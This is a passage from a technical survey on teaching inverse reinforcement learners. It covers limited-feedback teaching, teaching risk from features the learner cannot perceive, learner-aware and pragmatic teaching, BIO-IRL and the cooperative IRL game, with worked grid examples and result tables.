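BBoxTeacher's tests amount to 40 runs by the learner for every demonstration, more than most students would tolerate. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) limits the teacher to one run per demonstration. In each round, the teacher picks a starting state, the learner makes a run from it, and the teacher updates its estimate of the learner before giving a demonstration.

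The teacher must now use IRL itself to infer the learner's current reward from the learner's behaviour. Zayanov and colleagues combine three methods from earlier work. The teacher uses the value-at-risk rule to choose the starting state where its estimate of the learner might be most seriously wrong. It then applies maximum causal entropy IRL to the learner's run from that state to infer the learner's reward weights. Finally, it picks a demonstration using Yengera and colleagues' difficulty ratio, which favours runs that the learner is unlikely to produce and the teacher is likely to produce.

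Value-at-risk and standard IRL assume that the observed agent's reward stays the same, but a learner's reward changes after each lesson. Zayanov and colleagues adapted both methods to allow for this. The teacher starts from its previous estimate of the weights and takes 100 gradient steps to fit the latest run alone. When it chooses where to test, it also uses older runs, but their influence is multiplied by 0.4 each round, so a run from three rounds ago counts about 6% as much as the newest.

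The table shows the average number of rounds each of five teachers needed to reduce the learner's policy loss to a given level, over 16 trials in the car simulator.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Adapted inference, random tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Unadapted inference and choice of tests | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted inference and choice of tests | 8 | 19 | 46 |
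| Knows the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The full method needed about half as many demonstrations as random teaching, and exact knowledge of the learner's policy would have saved roughly another 40%. Choosing the tests carefully helped most at the start, but by the time the loss reached 0.5, it had saved only three rounds out of 49.

The teacher with the unadapted methods did worse at every level than random teaching, which uses no model of the learner. It did well for the first six rounds and then got worse, presumably because it had accumulated more and more runs that no longer reflected how the learner behaved.

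Whether the full method saves effort overall depends on how much effort a test takes. Each round of the full method includes a demonstration by the teacher and a test run by the learner, whereas a random teacher needs no tests. To reach a loss of 0.5, the full method used 46 of each, or 92 runs in total, against 96 for random teaching. To reach a loss of 1, it used 38 runs in total, against 36. The method is therefore worthwhile when demonstrations take much more effort than tests, as they might when a surgeon has to give them.

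The learner in this experiment scored each action by the features of the next cell and adjusted its weights to make the demonstrated actions more likely, without inferring a reward. The teacher still taught it well despite modelling it as a maximum causal entropy learner that plans ahead, which suggests that the method tolerates some error in the model of the learner. The experiment leaves open how well the method works with a real IRL learner. Zayanov and colleagues give no convergence guarantee, and they note that the teacher might choose better demonstrations if it accounted for its uncertainty about the learner.

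### When the learner reports what it knows

A learner could also tell the teacher what it has understood, so the teacher would not have to infer this from test runs. The corrective statements that Mirenzi and Admoni tested are an example, and their analysis shows how much worse an outdated picture of the learner can make the teaching.

With two features, the possible directions of the weight vector form a circle, and each comparison between two trajectories rules out half of it. Suppose the teacher thinks that the learner is still considering a range of 180°, but another teacher has already narrowed the range to 45°. The teacher's picture is four times too large, which Mirenzi and Admoni call two bits of drift. The teacher now picks a comparison that it expects to rule out three quarters of the 180°, which would also be worth two bits. If the learner has already ruled out those directions,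 the comparison teaches it nothing. In general, they prove that

bits delivered ≥ bits expected − drift

provided that the comparisons contain no errors and that the learner knows everything the teacher thinks it knows.

In this example, the learner could remove all the drift with one corrective statement that excludes the 135° the teacher wrongly believes to be open. A statement of the learner's average belief would exclude only directions more than 90° from that average. It would leave the teacher with a range of 112.5° and remove only 0.68 bits of drift, which helps explain why such statements did less well in the simulations.

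The effects with human teachers may have been small because people did not absorb the statements as completely as the simulated teachers did, although the robot assumed they did. Participants read a statement before each of their eight lessons with a given type of statement. They also had to say in their own words what the robot believed, but could answer "not sure".

Mirenzi and Admoni also assume that the teacher and the learner share the same features. If they do not, the learner's reports may omit the most important problem. For example, a learner that does not distinguish grey from white cannot report that it misses this difference.

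### Features the learner cannot perceive

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how much harm it can do when the learner sees different features from the teacher. The true reward is w\*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the feature vector of state s and w\* has length 1. The learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A represents its "worldview". In the simplest case, A leaves out some features.

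The learner tries to match the teacher's feature expectations as far as it can perceive them. If two policies differ only in a direction v for which Av = 0, they look identical to the learner, though their true returns may be far apart. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This is the length of the part of w\* that lies in directions the learner cannot perceive. It is 0 if the learner perceives everything that matters to the reward and 1 if it perceives none of it.

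Suppose that the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T to within ε, as the learner sees it. Haug and colleagues prove that the difference in true return satisfies

|w\*·(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*)·diam

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to those the learner misses, and diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The first term comes from imperfect imitation and shrinks as the learner matches the demonstrations more closely. The second term does not depend on ε, so better imitation cannot reduce it.

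The six-cell grid has only two features, so the risk for different learners is easy to work out. The true weights (−1, −3) become (−0.32, −0.95) when scaled to length 1. Each learner in the table sees the detour from the top right and matches it perfectly in the features it perceives. The table shows the worst behaviour compatible with a perfect match, along with the loss and the bound in the grid's original units.

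| What the learner perceives | Teaching risk | Worst behaviour that looks like the detour | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both colours | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| only grey | 0.32 | stays on white cells forever | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| cells, but not their colour | 0.45 | waits two extra steps in the grey cell, then exits | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| only white | 0.95 | spends five steps on white, then stays in grey forever | 17.7 | 38.2 |

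The bound is between two and four times the actual worst case. A higher risk also doesn't always mean a larger possible loss. The colour-blind learner has a higher risk than the one that perceives only grey, but it can lose less because it has to leave the grid on time to match the number of cells. The teaching risk measures how much of the reward the learner misses, but the loss also depends on how far the environment lets policies differ in the missing direction.

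Haug and colleagues found similar results in experiments on learners with random worldviews in 20×20 grids, where each 2×2 block of cells had its own feature and random reward weight. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less, but many learners did well even when their risk was fairly high. High risk did less harm when the discount factor was close to 1. A learner then has time to reach a distant reward, so it can do well if it recognises any one of the good places.

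Haug and colleagues also claim that, whenever the risk is above zero, the optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward it can express. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. But they study MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where that set has corners and the claim can fail. In the grid, the learner that perceives only grey has a risk of 0.32, but the detour is optimal for it under any penalty on grey. A companion result limits how suboptimal the optimal policy can look, and this limit falls to zero as the risk does.

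Even when the learner's worldview is fixed, a teacher can reduce the danger by demonstrating a different policy. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that matches this policy's visits to the middle cell might instead alternate between the first two cells and earn −0.75. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner will earn either 0.25 or −0.25. This improves the worst case, but not the average if the learner is equally likely to choose either side.

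### Choosing which feature to teach

A better remedy is to change what the learner perceives. For a person, this could mean pointing out a quantity they had ignored, and for a robot, installing a sensor. In Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGreedy, the teacher has a fixed list of features it can teach. In each round, the teacher picks the feature that would lower the teaching risk most and teaches it, which adds a row to the matrix A. The learner then trains again on the teacher's demonstrations, now using the new feature as well.

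The problem is interesting only if the list of teachable features is limited. If the teacher could teach any feature, it would teach the reward itself, w\*·φ(s), and the risk would immediately drop to zero.

When the learner is missing some of the original features and the teacher can add them one at a time, TRGreedy picks the missing feature with the largest weight. With the car simulator's reward weights, a driver that perceives everything except pedestrians in its own cell has a teaching risk of 0.8, while one that misses only grass has a risk of 0.04. If a driver lacked both features, TRGreedy would teach it about pedestrians first. The rule does not account for how often each feature occurs, so in a region with much grass and very few pedestrians it might choose the less useful feature.

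Haug and colleagues compared TRGreedy with two other ways of choosing among 70 randomly generated features, in 100 random grids. TRGreedy did much better than a random choice and slightly worse than a teacher that simulated the learner's training with every remaining feature and picked the one with the best result. That teacher took far longer to run and had to know the learner's algorithm, whereas TRGreedy needs only the true reward and the directions that the learner cannot perceive.

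In practice, the teacher may not know those directions either. The failure on T8 suggests that a loss that persists after many demonstrations may be a sign that the learner lacks a feature. On T8, the missing feature was the combination of the HOV lane and police. If the teacher had been able to add it, the linear learner could have represented the reward.

### A learner with its own preferences

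A learner may perceive everything that matters and still not copy what it sees. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a robot that demonstrates how to roast a chicken to a vegetarian. Their learner weighs imitation against its own preferences by choosing the policy π that maximises

H(π) − C_r × (mismatch with the demonstrations) − C_c × (violation of its preferences)

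H(π) is the causal entropy from the MCE learner, C_r is the weight the learner gives to imitation, and C_c is the weight it gives to its own preferences. When both weights are very large and C_c is much larger than C_r, the preferences become hard constraints. The learner then picks, from the policies that satisfy them, the one whose feature expectations are closest to the teacher's.

In the six-cell grid, suppose the learner refuses to enter the bottom middle cell, which makes the detour impossible. The teacher ignores this and demonstrates the detour, which has feature expectations of (4.095, 0). The closest the learner can get is (4.17, 0.64), by waiting on white cells for about three extra steps and then going through the grey cell. It does not know that white cells carry a penalty, so it copies the amount of white in the demonstration as if that were part of the goal. Its return is −6.09.

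If the teacher had demonstrated the direct route, the learner could have copied it exactly and earned −4.51. The teacher has a better route, but the direct one is the best available to this learner. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows the learner's constraints can never do worse by taking them into account. Whatever policy the learner would follow after seeing the optimal one satisfies its constraints, so the teacher could demonstrate that policy directly, or a better one that also satisfies them if it exists. In the grid, the improvement is 1.58.

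Their experiments used 10×10 grids in which an agent collects stars worth 1, pluses worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. Green distractors lay on or near some stars, and yellow distractors lay on or near some pluses. Five learners differed in how many of the distractors they avoided and how far away they stayed. Their preferences were soft, with C_r = 5 and C_c = 10. The table gives each learner's average reward after teaching.

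| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores preferences | Teacher adapts |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| green within one cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| green within two cells, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| green within two cells, yellow within one | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| green and yellow within two cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The teacher who ignored preferences demonstrated how to collect stars. Learners that avoided green would not go near the stars and inferred no positive reward for anything else, so they earned almost nothing. The teacher who adapted could demonstrate how to collect other objects. With this teacher, the learner that avoided only green earned 7.20, which is 90% of what the unconstrained learner earned, as expected if it collected pluses instead of stars. Adapting could not remove the constraints, and rewards were lower for learners with stricter ones.

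The teacher finds these lessons by searching for the demonstrations from which the learner will derive the most rewarding policy. Evaluating each candidate involves solving the learner's own optimisation problem, so Tschiatschek and colleagues replace that problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Because the combined problem can have several local optima, the teacher searches from two starting points, one based on what the learner infers from the optimal policy, and keeps the better result.

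The gain from adapting to a learner depends on how firmly the learner holds its preferences. With C_r = 10 and C_c = 1, all the learners cared more about imitation, and both teachers brought them to about 8.4. With C_r = 10 and C_c = 5, the learner that avoided only green earned about 8.1 with either teacher, but the next learner in the table still earned only 0.01 with the teacher that ignored its preferences, compared with 5.20 with the one that adapted to them. The layout also favoured adaptation, because Tschiatschek and colleagues deliberately put distractors beside the most valuable objects. A teacher can safely ignore a learner's preferences if they rarely conflict with the best behaviour.

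### Discovering what the learner will not do

A teacher who does not know the learner's constraints can discover them by watching how the learner responds. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two methods for hard constraints. In each round, the teacher demonstrates a policy, observes the feature expectations of the policy the learner adopts, and adjusts the next lesson.

In the first method, AdAware-Vol, the teacher starts by demonstrating the optimal policy and gradually rules out what the learner cannot or will not do. The learner always picks the acceptable point closest to the demonstration, and the set of acceptable points is convex. A line through the learner's response, perpendicular to the segment joining it to the demonstration, therefore has no acceptable points on the demonstration's side, since otherwise the learner could have moved closer. The teacher discards that side and demonstrates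 the best remaining policy.

In the grid, the learner's response to the detour rules out every policy that avoids the grey cell at least as well as the detour and takes no longer. The best remaining policy is the direct route, which the learner copies exactly, so the teaching ends after two rounds. In general, when the method stops, the learner's return is within a chosen tolerance of the best its constraints allow. With m linear constraints and d reward features, the number of rounds is at most of order mᵈ, which grows very quickly with d.

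AdAware-Lin starts from the learner's present behaviour instead. The teacher takes the learner's feature expectations, moves them in the direction of the true reward weights, and demonstrates a policy with the resulting values. A binary search finds how far the teacher can move them before no such policy exists. The learner's return rises every round and comes within 2ε of the best possible after on the order of 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee assumes the teacher can always find a policy at least a certain distance ahead of the learner, which may not hold near the limits of what the environment allows.

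In the experiments, both methods quickly performed nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints. They did much better than a teacher who ignored the constraints, and better than a cautious one who assumed the learner avoided every distractor. With AdAware-Vol, the learner's reward fell slightly in later rounds because the simulated learner only approximated the closest acceptable policy, which led the teacher to rule out the wrong region. AdAware-Lin did not have this problem.

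Both methods require the learner's exact feature expectations after every lesson, which Zayanov and colleagues' teacher does not have. A teacher who sees only one run may also be unable to tell why the learner departed from the demonstration. If a learner in the grid sees the detour and then goes through the grey cell, it may still have the wrong weights, be unable to perceive the colour, or refuse to enter the bottom middle cell. The teacher should repeat the detour in the first case, teach the feature in the second, and demonstrate the direct route in the third. None of these experiments required the teacher to work out which explanation was correct.

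## Learners that know they are being taught

Every learner so far has been literal, meaning that it treats a demonstration as the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour. SCOT and the omniscient teacher choose carefully what to show, but the learner draws the same conclusions as if it had come across the demonstrator by chance. A pragmatic learner takes into account that a teacher chose the demonstration to inform it, so it can also learn from what the teacher could have shown but did not.

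### What the choice of an example implies

Suppose a demonstrator starts in the bottom middle cell of the six-cell grid and goes left, then up to the exit. Under reward A, with weights (−1, −3), this is the only optimal route. Under reward B, with weights (−1, −1), going up through the grey cell and then left is just as good. The learner initially gives the two rewards equal probability.

The right conclusion depends on how the learner assumes the demonstrator chose the route. If the learner only rules out rewards inconsistent with the route, the probability of A stays at 0.5. If it assumes that the demonstrator picks at random among optimal routes, going left has probability 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so the probability of A rises to 0.67. The Bayesian learner in the earlier sections reasons this way.

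Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider what follows if a teacher chose the example to help. A teacher with reward B would rather go through the grey cell, because only that route reveals B. Going left is therefore stronger evidence for A than it would be from someone who was simply heading for the exit. Their model consists of two equations:

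P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis (in the grid, a reward), d is an example (a route), and P(h) is the learner's prior. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples consistent with h, and as α grows without limit, it uses only the most informative ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They argue that a teacher who sometimes gives the second-best example is less vulnerable to mistaken assumptions about the learner.

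Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a literal learner and alternate between the two equations. A literal learner believes B with probability 0.33 after seeing the left route, and with certainty after seeing the grey route. A teacher with reward B therefore chooses the left and grey routes in the proportion 0.33 to 1, so it goes left a quarter of the time. A teacher with reward A always goes left. A learner who knows this and sees the left route gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80.

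| Rounds of teaching and interpretation | Chance that a teacher with reward B goes left | Learner's belief in A after seeing "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal learner) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

The belief approaches certainty, but it takes 49 rounds to reach 0.99. It rises faster with a more determined teacher, reaching 0.91 after one round when α = 2. In the limit, going left means A and going through the grey cell means B, so one demonstration is always enough.

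The same reasoning applies to the threshold example, in which the teacher needed two points. A learner that knows the teacher always shows the first positive point can identify the threshold from that point alone.

The equations usually have more than one solution, so they don't determine such an agreement by themselves. If both rewards permitted both routes, "left means A", "left means B" and a teacher who picked at random would all satisfy the equations. The starting point determines which solution the rounds lead to. Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling, the process a learner would assume if nobody were teaching. They stress that the equations describe where rational teaching and learning end up, and that people may get there without explicitly reasoning "she thinks that I think".

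Shafto and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by having 73 students play a game about rectangles hidden on a board. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, marking points inside or outside a rectangle to help a learner guess where it was. The model predicts that teachers will put two inside points in opposite corners, since a learner who expects this can draw the tightest rectangle around them. After correcting for area, 87% of the points teachers placed inside were in the corners, compared with 50% for random placement. Of the points outside, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Students who guessed a rectangle from examples they believed a teacher had chosen tended to draw it with the examples in its corners.

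### Showing a task instead of doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) applied the teacher's half of this model to IRL in *Showing versus doing*. Their demonstrator first predicts how someone merely doing the task would act under each candidate reward, using a softmax rule like the one in Bayesian IRL. It then works out what an observer would infer from each trajectory, and favours trajectories that would lead the observer to assign the true reward a high probability. This is one round of the recursion, and the observer is still literal, assuming that the demonstrator is merely doing the task.

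The model can favour one of two equally good routes to the same goal. In the smallest case that Ho and colleagues analyse, the grid again has two rows of three cells. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the bottom middle and the two possible goals are in the top corners. The demonstrator can reach the left goal by going left and then up, or up and then left. Going left first is the clearer signal, because someone heading for the right goal would have to make two mistakes to reach the left one that way, but only one mistake after going up first.

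In the first of two experiments, 59 people recruited online moved to one of three goals in a larger grid. Half (the "Do" group) earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The others (the "Show" group) earned a bonus based on how well a partner did at the task after seeing their moves. Two of the goals each had three trials in which one way of entering the goal was more revealing. The Show group chose that way in 1.82 of the three trials on average, and the Do group in 1.05. On the way to the third goal, the Show group also changed direction more often, which the model did not predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to look as if they were heading straight for the goal.

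The second experiment is closer to the usual IRL problem, because the reward depended on features that would recur in a new grid. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a prize. The 58 participants first practised with all eight reward functions. Both groups were then told which colours were safe, and the Show group also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid.

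| Behaviour | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who meant to teach wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between two safe colours. More random behaviour would also increase variety, but the teaching model fitted the Show group better than an ordinary planner whose level of noise was free to vary. The two groups earned about the same number of points, partly because safe tiles carried no penalty and a detour over them wasted only time. In the six-cell grid, where every step carries a penalty, a teacher would lose points by signalling this way.

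Ho and colleagues then gave the participants' trajectories to maximum likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that does not model teaching. It recovered weights closer to the true ones from the Show group than from the Do group, and did the same with trajectories generated by the two models. A literal learner can thus benefit from a person's intention to teach without modelling it. For example, if someone steps onto an orange tile when a white one would have served as well, the step is evidence that orange carries no penalty, because an ordinary planner would have avoided a penalised tile.

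Ho and colleagues may have helped the learner in this test by allowing only the goal's weight to be positive. Without that restriction, a literal learner that sees someone go back and forth between orange and purple tiles might conclude that those tiles earn points, since an agent collecting points would do the same. This risk arises because the learner does not account for the possibility that the movement is a signal. The experiment does not show how large the risk is.

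### What an observer gains from knowing

*Showing versus doing* left open whether an observer learns more if it knows that the demonstrator is teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) address this question with a fuller model in *Communication in Action*. Their demonstrator aims both to earn points and to change what an observer believes, and it plans its actions by considering their effects on both goals. A literal observer interprets the behaviour as an attempt to earn points, while a pragmatic observer infers which combination of reward and wish to inform would have produced it.

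The first study by Ho and colleagues appears to reuse the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, with the same task and the same 58 people, so it does not independently replicate the earlier result. The new evidence comes from observers who watched the demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Some knew that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, and the others were not told. Ho and colleagues report that accuracy was 1.5 times higher for Show than for Do demonstrations, and 1.14 times higher for observers who knew the demonstrator's purpose.

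These figures match the odds ratios from a logistic regression, so the effects are smaller than they sound. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 78%, and multiplying them by 1.14 gives 73%. Accuracy improved mostly because of what the demonstrator did, and only a little because the observer knew the demonstrator's purpose. Yet that knowledge raised confidence by 3.57 points, about as much as the 3.34 points from a Show demonstration.

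In the second study, the demonstrators had to convey how the environment worked, and signalling could lose them points. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the player over the next tile. They did so three quarters of the time in rounds where they were strong, and a quarter of the time in rounds where they were weak. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Forty-one people tried to show a partner which kind of jumper they had, and 39 simply played. Those showing a partner jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

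The risky jumps are informative because nobody would try to clear a red tile with a weak jumper. An observer who reasons about intentions can therefore infer, even from a failed jump, that the player expected it to work. Ho and colleagues simulated a demonstrator whose observer could learn only from how often jumps succeeded. This demonstrator jumped more than an ordinary player but did not take the extra risks that people took.

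Another 320 people watched these rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.31, which would raise a 70% chance of being correct to 84%. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was trying to inform them made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that knowing this could add little because there were only two possibilities and the demonstrations were already clear.

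Interpretation seems to matter more when the demonstration is ambiguous. Ho and colleagues model a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which a wooden block picked up some paper clips while an adult was tidying up. Depending on the condition, the adult seemed to drop the block on the clips, placed it there deliberately, or first told the child to watch. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. The four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paper clips with them if the adult had told them to watch, but whether the adult had dropped or placed the block made no detectable difference. The physical evidence was the same in every condition. A pragmatic observer can explain putting the block on the clips as the point of the demonstration, while a literal observer sees only a flaw in the tidying.

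A learner can infer whether it is being taught instead of assuming it. Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that inferred both the reward and whether the demonstrator meant to communicate. It learned more from the Show group than from the Do group, and it rated the Show group as more likely to be communicating. The difference was modest in the coloured-tile task and larger with the jumpers.

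### How well people choose demonstrations

People who want to teach give more informative demonstrations than people who don't. Cakmak and Lopes tested how close these demonstrations come to the best possible ones, using the four navigation tasks on which they had run their own teaching algorithm. Each participant, recruited online and paid 25 cents, taught one task to a robot bound for another planet. When the participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from there, and the participant could submit that path as a demonstration or try another square. Participants therefore couldn't make mistakes in carrying out the task, so any shortfall had to come from their choice of what to show.

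Half of the groups taught without help. The others first read advice, based on the algorithm's choices, that a demonstration is most informative when the demonstrator has to decide between real alternatives and least informative when any preference would lead to the same path. The unaided teachers chose suboptimal demonstrations, and the advice made demonstrations more informative.

The two lines of research are compatible because Ho and colleagues compare teaching with not teaching, while Cakmak and Lopes compare human teaching with an algorithm's. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A person can show that orange is safe by walking on it, but Cakmak and Lopes's harder tasks require calculating the square from which a longer route is only just worth taking. Participants in the coloured-tile experiment had also practised with all eight rewards, so they knew which alternatives their partner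 might be considering.

These results suggest that a pragmatic learner should be careful about how much it infers from a person's choices. If the teacher did not notice a more revealing starting square, the learner can infer nothing from its absence from the lesson.

### A likelihood that includes informativeness

Brown and Niekum built a pragmatic learner for IRL, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It looks for a reward under which the demonstrations seem both optimal and well chosen:

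P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) × ∏ P((s,a) | R)

The product is the usual softmax likelihood of Bayesian IRL. The first factor lowers the likelihood of a reward R if a good teacher of R would have shown something more informative than D. The parameter λ represents the learner's confidence that it has such a teacher. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

To find the information gap for a candidate reward, the learner puts itself in the teacher's place.

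1. It computes the optimal policy under R and the half-spaces that define that policy's behavioural equivalence class.
2. It runs SCOT to find the demonstrations that a teacher of R would give, and keeps as many of them as it has actually received.
3. It scores both sets by how closely the half-spaces they imply line up with those of the equivalence class. Two half-spaces with the same boundary and direction score 1, and the score falls in proportion to the angle between them.
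4. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores.

In the six-cell grid, suppose that the learner has seen only the run from the bottom right, which establishes w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. If the true weights were (−1, −3), SCOT would have started from the top right and established the whole class, for a score of 1. The run from the bottom right matches one of the two half-spaces and misses the other by 23.5°, so its score is 0.935 and the gap is 0.065. With λ = 1 this gap barely changes the likelihood of (−1, −3), but with λ = 100 it divides that likelihood by nearly 700. If the true weights were (−1, −2), a teacher would need both runs and could reasonably begin with the one from the bottom right. If SCOT does so, the gap is zero. With λ = 100, the learner therefore strongly favors (−1, −2) over (−1, −3), although the run is optimal under both rewards and ordinary Bayesian IRL would hardly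 distinguish them.

This conclusion is right if the demonstrator teaches the way SCOT does. But if the demonstrator has the weights (−1, −3) and just happened to start in the bottom right, the learner has rejected the correct weights. Later work on cooperative games found that wrongly assuming a person is teaching can hurt a learner more than failing to notice that they are.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the method with a chain of states coloured orange, white or black, where the agent can move in two directions. The learner sees one short run that is consistent with several policies. Bayesian IRL gives a likelihood of 1 to every reward that leads to any of them. BIO-IRL favours the rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If the teacher had preferred black to both other colours, the most informative run would have gone from the leftmost state to the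 rightmost. The teacher did not show that run, so the learner considers this preference less likely. Increasing λ from 1 to 10 strengthens the effect.

Brown and Niekum's larger test was a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball starts somewhere on a table divided into a 6×6 grid and has to go into one of four bins in the corners. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for being on the table, so the best bin depends on the demonstrator's preferences and on how far away each bin is. They generated 50 random rewards, produced demonstrations for each, and gave the demonstrations one at a time to BIO-IRL (with λ = 100) and to ordinary Bayesian IRL. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations to reach a low share of wrong actions and a low policy loss.

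SCOT generated the demonstrations in this test, and it is also the teacher that BIO-IRL assumes. When the learner considers the true reward, it runs SCOT and, ties aside, gets the same demonstrations it received. The gap is then zero, so the true reward has the highest possible score for informativeness after every demonstration. The experiment therefore measures how much a pragmatic learner gains when its model of the teacher is exactly right, and gives little evidence of how it would do with a human teacher.

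The formula is also simpler than full pragmatic inference. In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher's probabilities for a given hypothesis add up to 1 over all the examples it could give. BIO-IRL doesn't normalise in this way, so a reward that many different demonstrations would teach equally well scores too highly. The gap is an absolute difference, so a reward loses likelihood even when the demonstrations would teach it better than SCOT's own choice, which can happen because SCOT is greedy. The learner's reasoning also takes extra computation, since it may have to plan a lesson for every reward it considers, although Brown and Niekum save some of this work by reusing equivalence classes.

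Human teachers also differ from SCOT in the runs they choose. SCOT selects only optimal ones, while the people in the coloured-tile experiment taught partly by wandering and doubling back. This matters for BIO-IRL because it still multiplies by the ordinary softmax likelihood, whose confidence parameter Brown and Niekum set to 100. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.95, wasting one step before reaching it lowers the return by 0.05, which makes that action about 150 times less likely than the best one. The learner would therefore treat a detour as strong evidence against the true reward, even if the teacher took it to communicate that reward.

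## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: teaching as a result of shared reward

The teachers discussed so far, from SCOT's to the Show group in Ho and colleagues' experiments, all set out to teach. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. They ask when the human would do better by teaching, without assuming that the human wants to teach.

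"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons why ordinary IRL is a poor way to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that the person values coffee, but it shouldn't start pursuing coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, IRL assumes that the person is just doing the task well. The person could teach the robot more efficiently by explaining the steps and showing where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does. Ordinary IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching or questioning.

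### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has the following parts:

- a set S of world states, with a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- transition probabilities, which depend on what both players do
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, which play the role of the reward weights w
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's
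- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ

The initial state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far. The robot does not observe the rewards it receives, because it could use them to work out θ.

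A solution is a pair of policies, and the optimal pair maximizes expected discounted reward. The players have no conflict of interest, so the only obstacle is that the robot doesn't know θ. In the principal–agent problem in economics, by contrast, an employer has to motivate an employee who has desires of their own. The human gains by teaching whenever the robot's better-informed actions add more reward than the human gives up to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) restates the idea that the human may act both to generate reward directly and to improve the outcome by influencing the robot.

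This incentive to teach depends on treating the human as a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, in which an assistant infers a hidden goal but the human is part of the environment. The human in that model behaves the same way whatever the assistant is likely to infer, and so has no reason to teach.

The game also assumes that both players know the distribution from which chance draws θ. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that a human does not draw preferences from a distribution, and suggested that it might be better to read the distribution as the robot's prior (NIPS, reviews page for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). On that reading, the human still has to know the robot's prior to predict what the robot will infer.

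### Why the robot's belief is enough

Games in which players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to track what the other has seen and what the other believes about them. The general problem, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the human sees everything the robot sees, and the only private information is θ, which never changes.

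Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees the state and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. In the six-cell grid, for example, the rule might be "go left if the grey weight is −3, and up if it is −1". The human then takes the action listed for the true θ.

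The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for one agent that cannot see the whole state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, or 60 with six cells and ten possible rewards.

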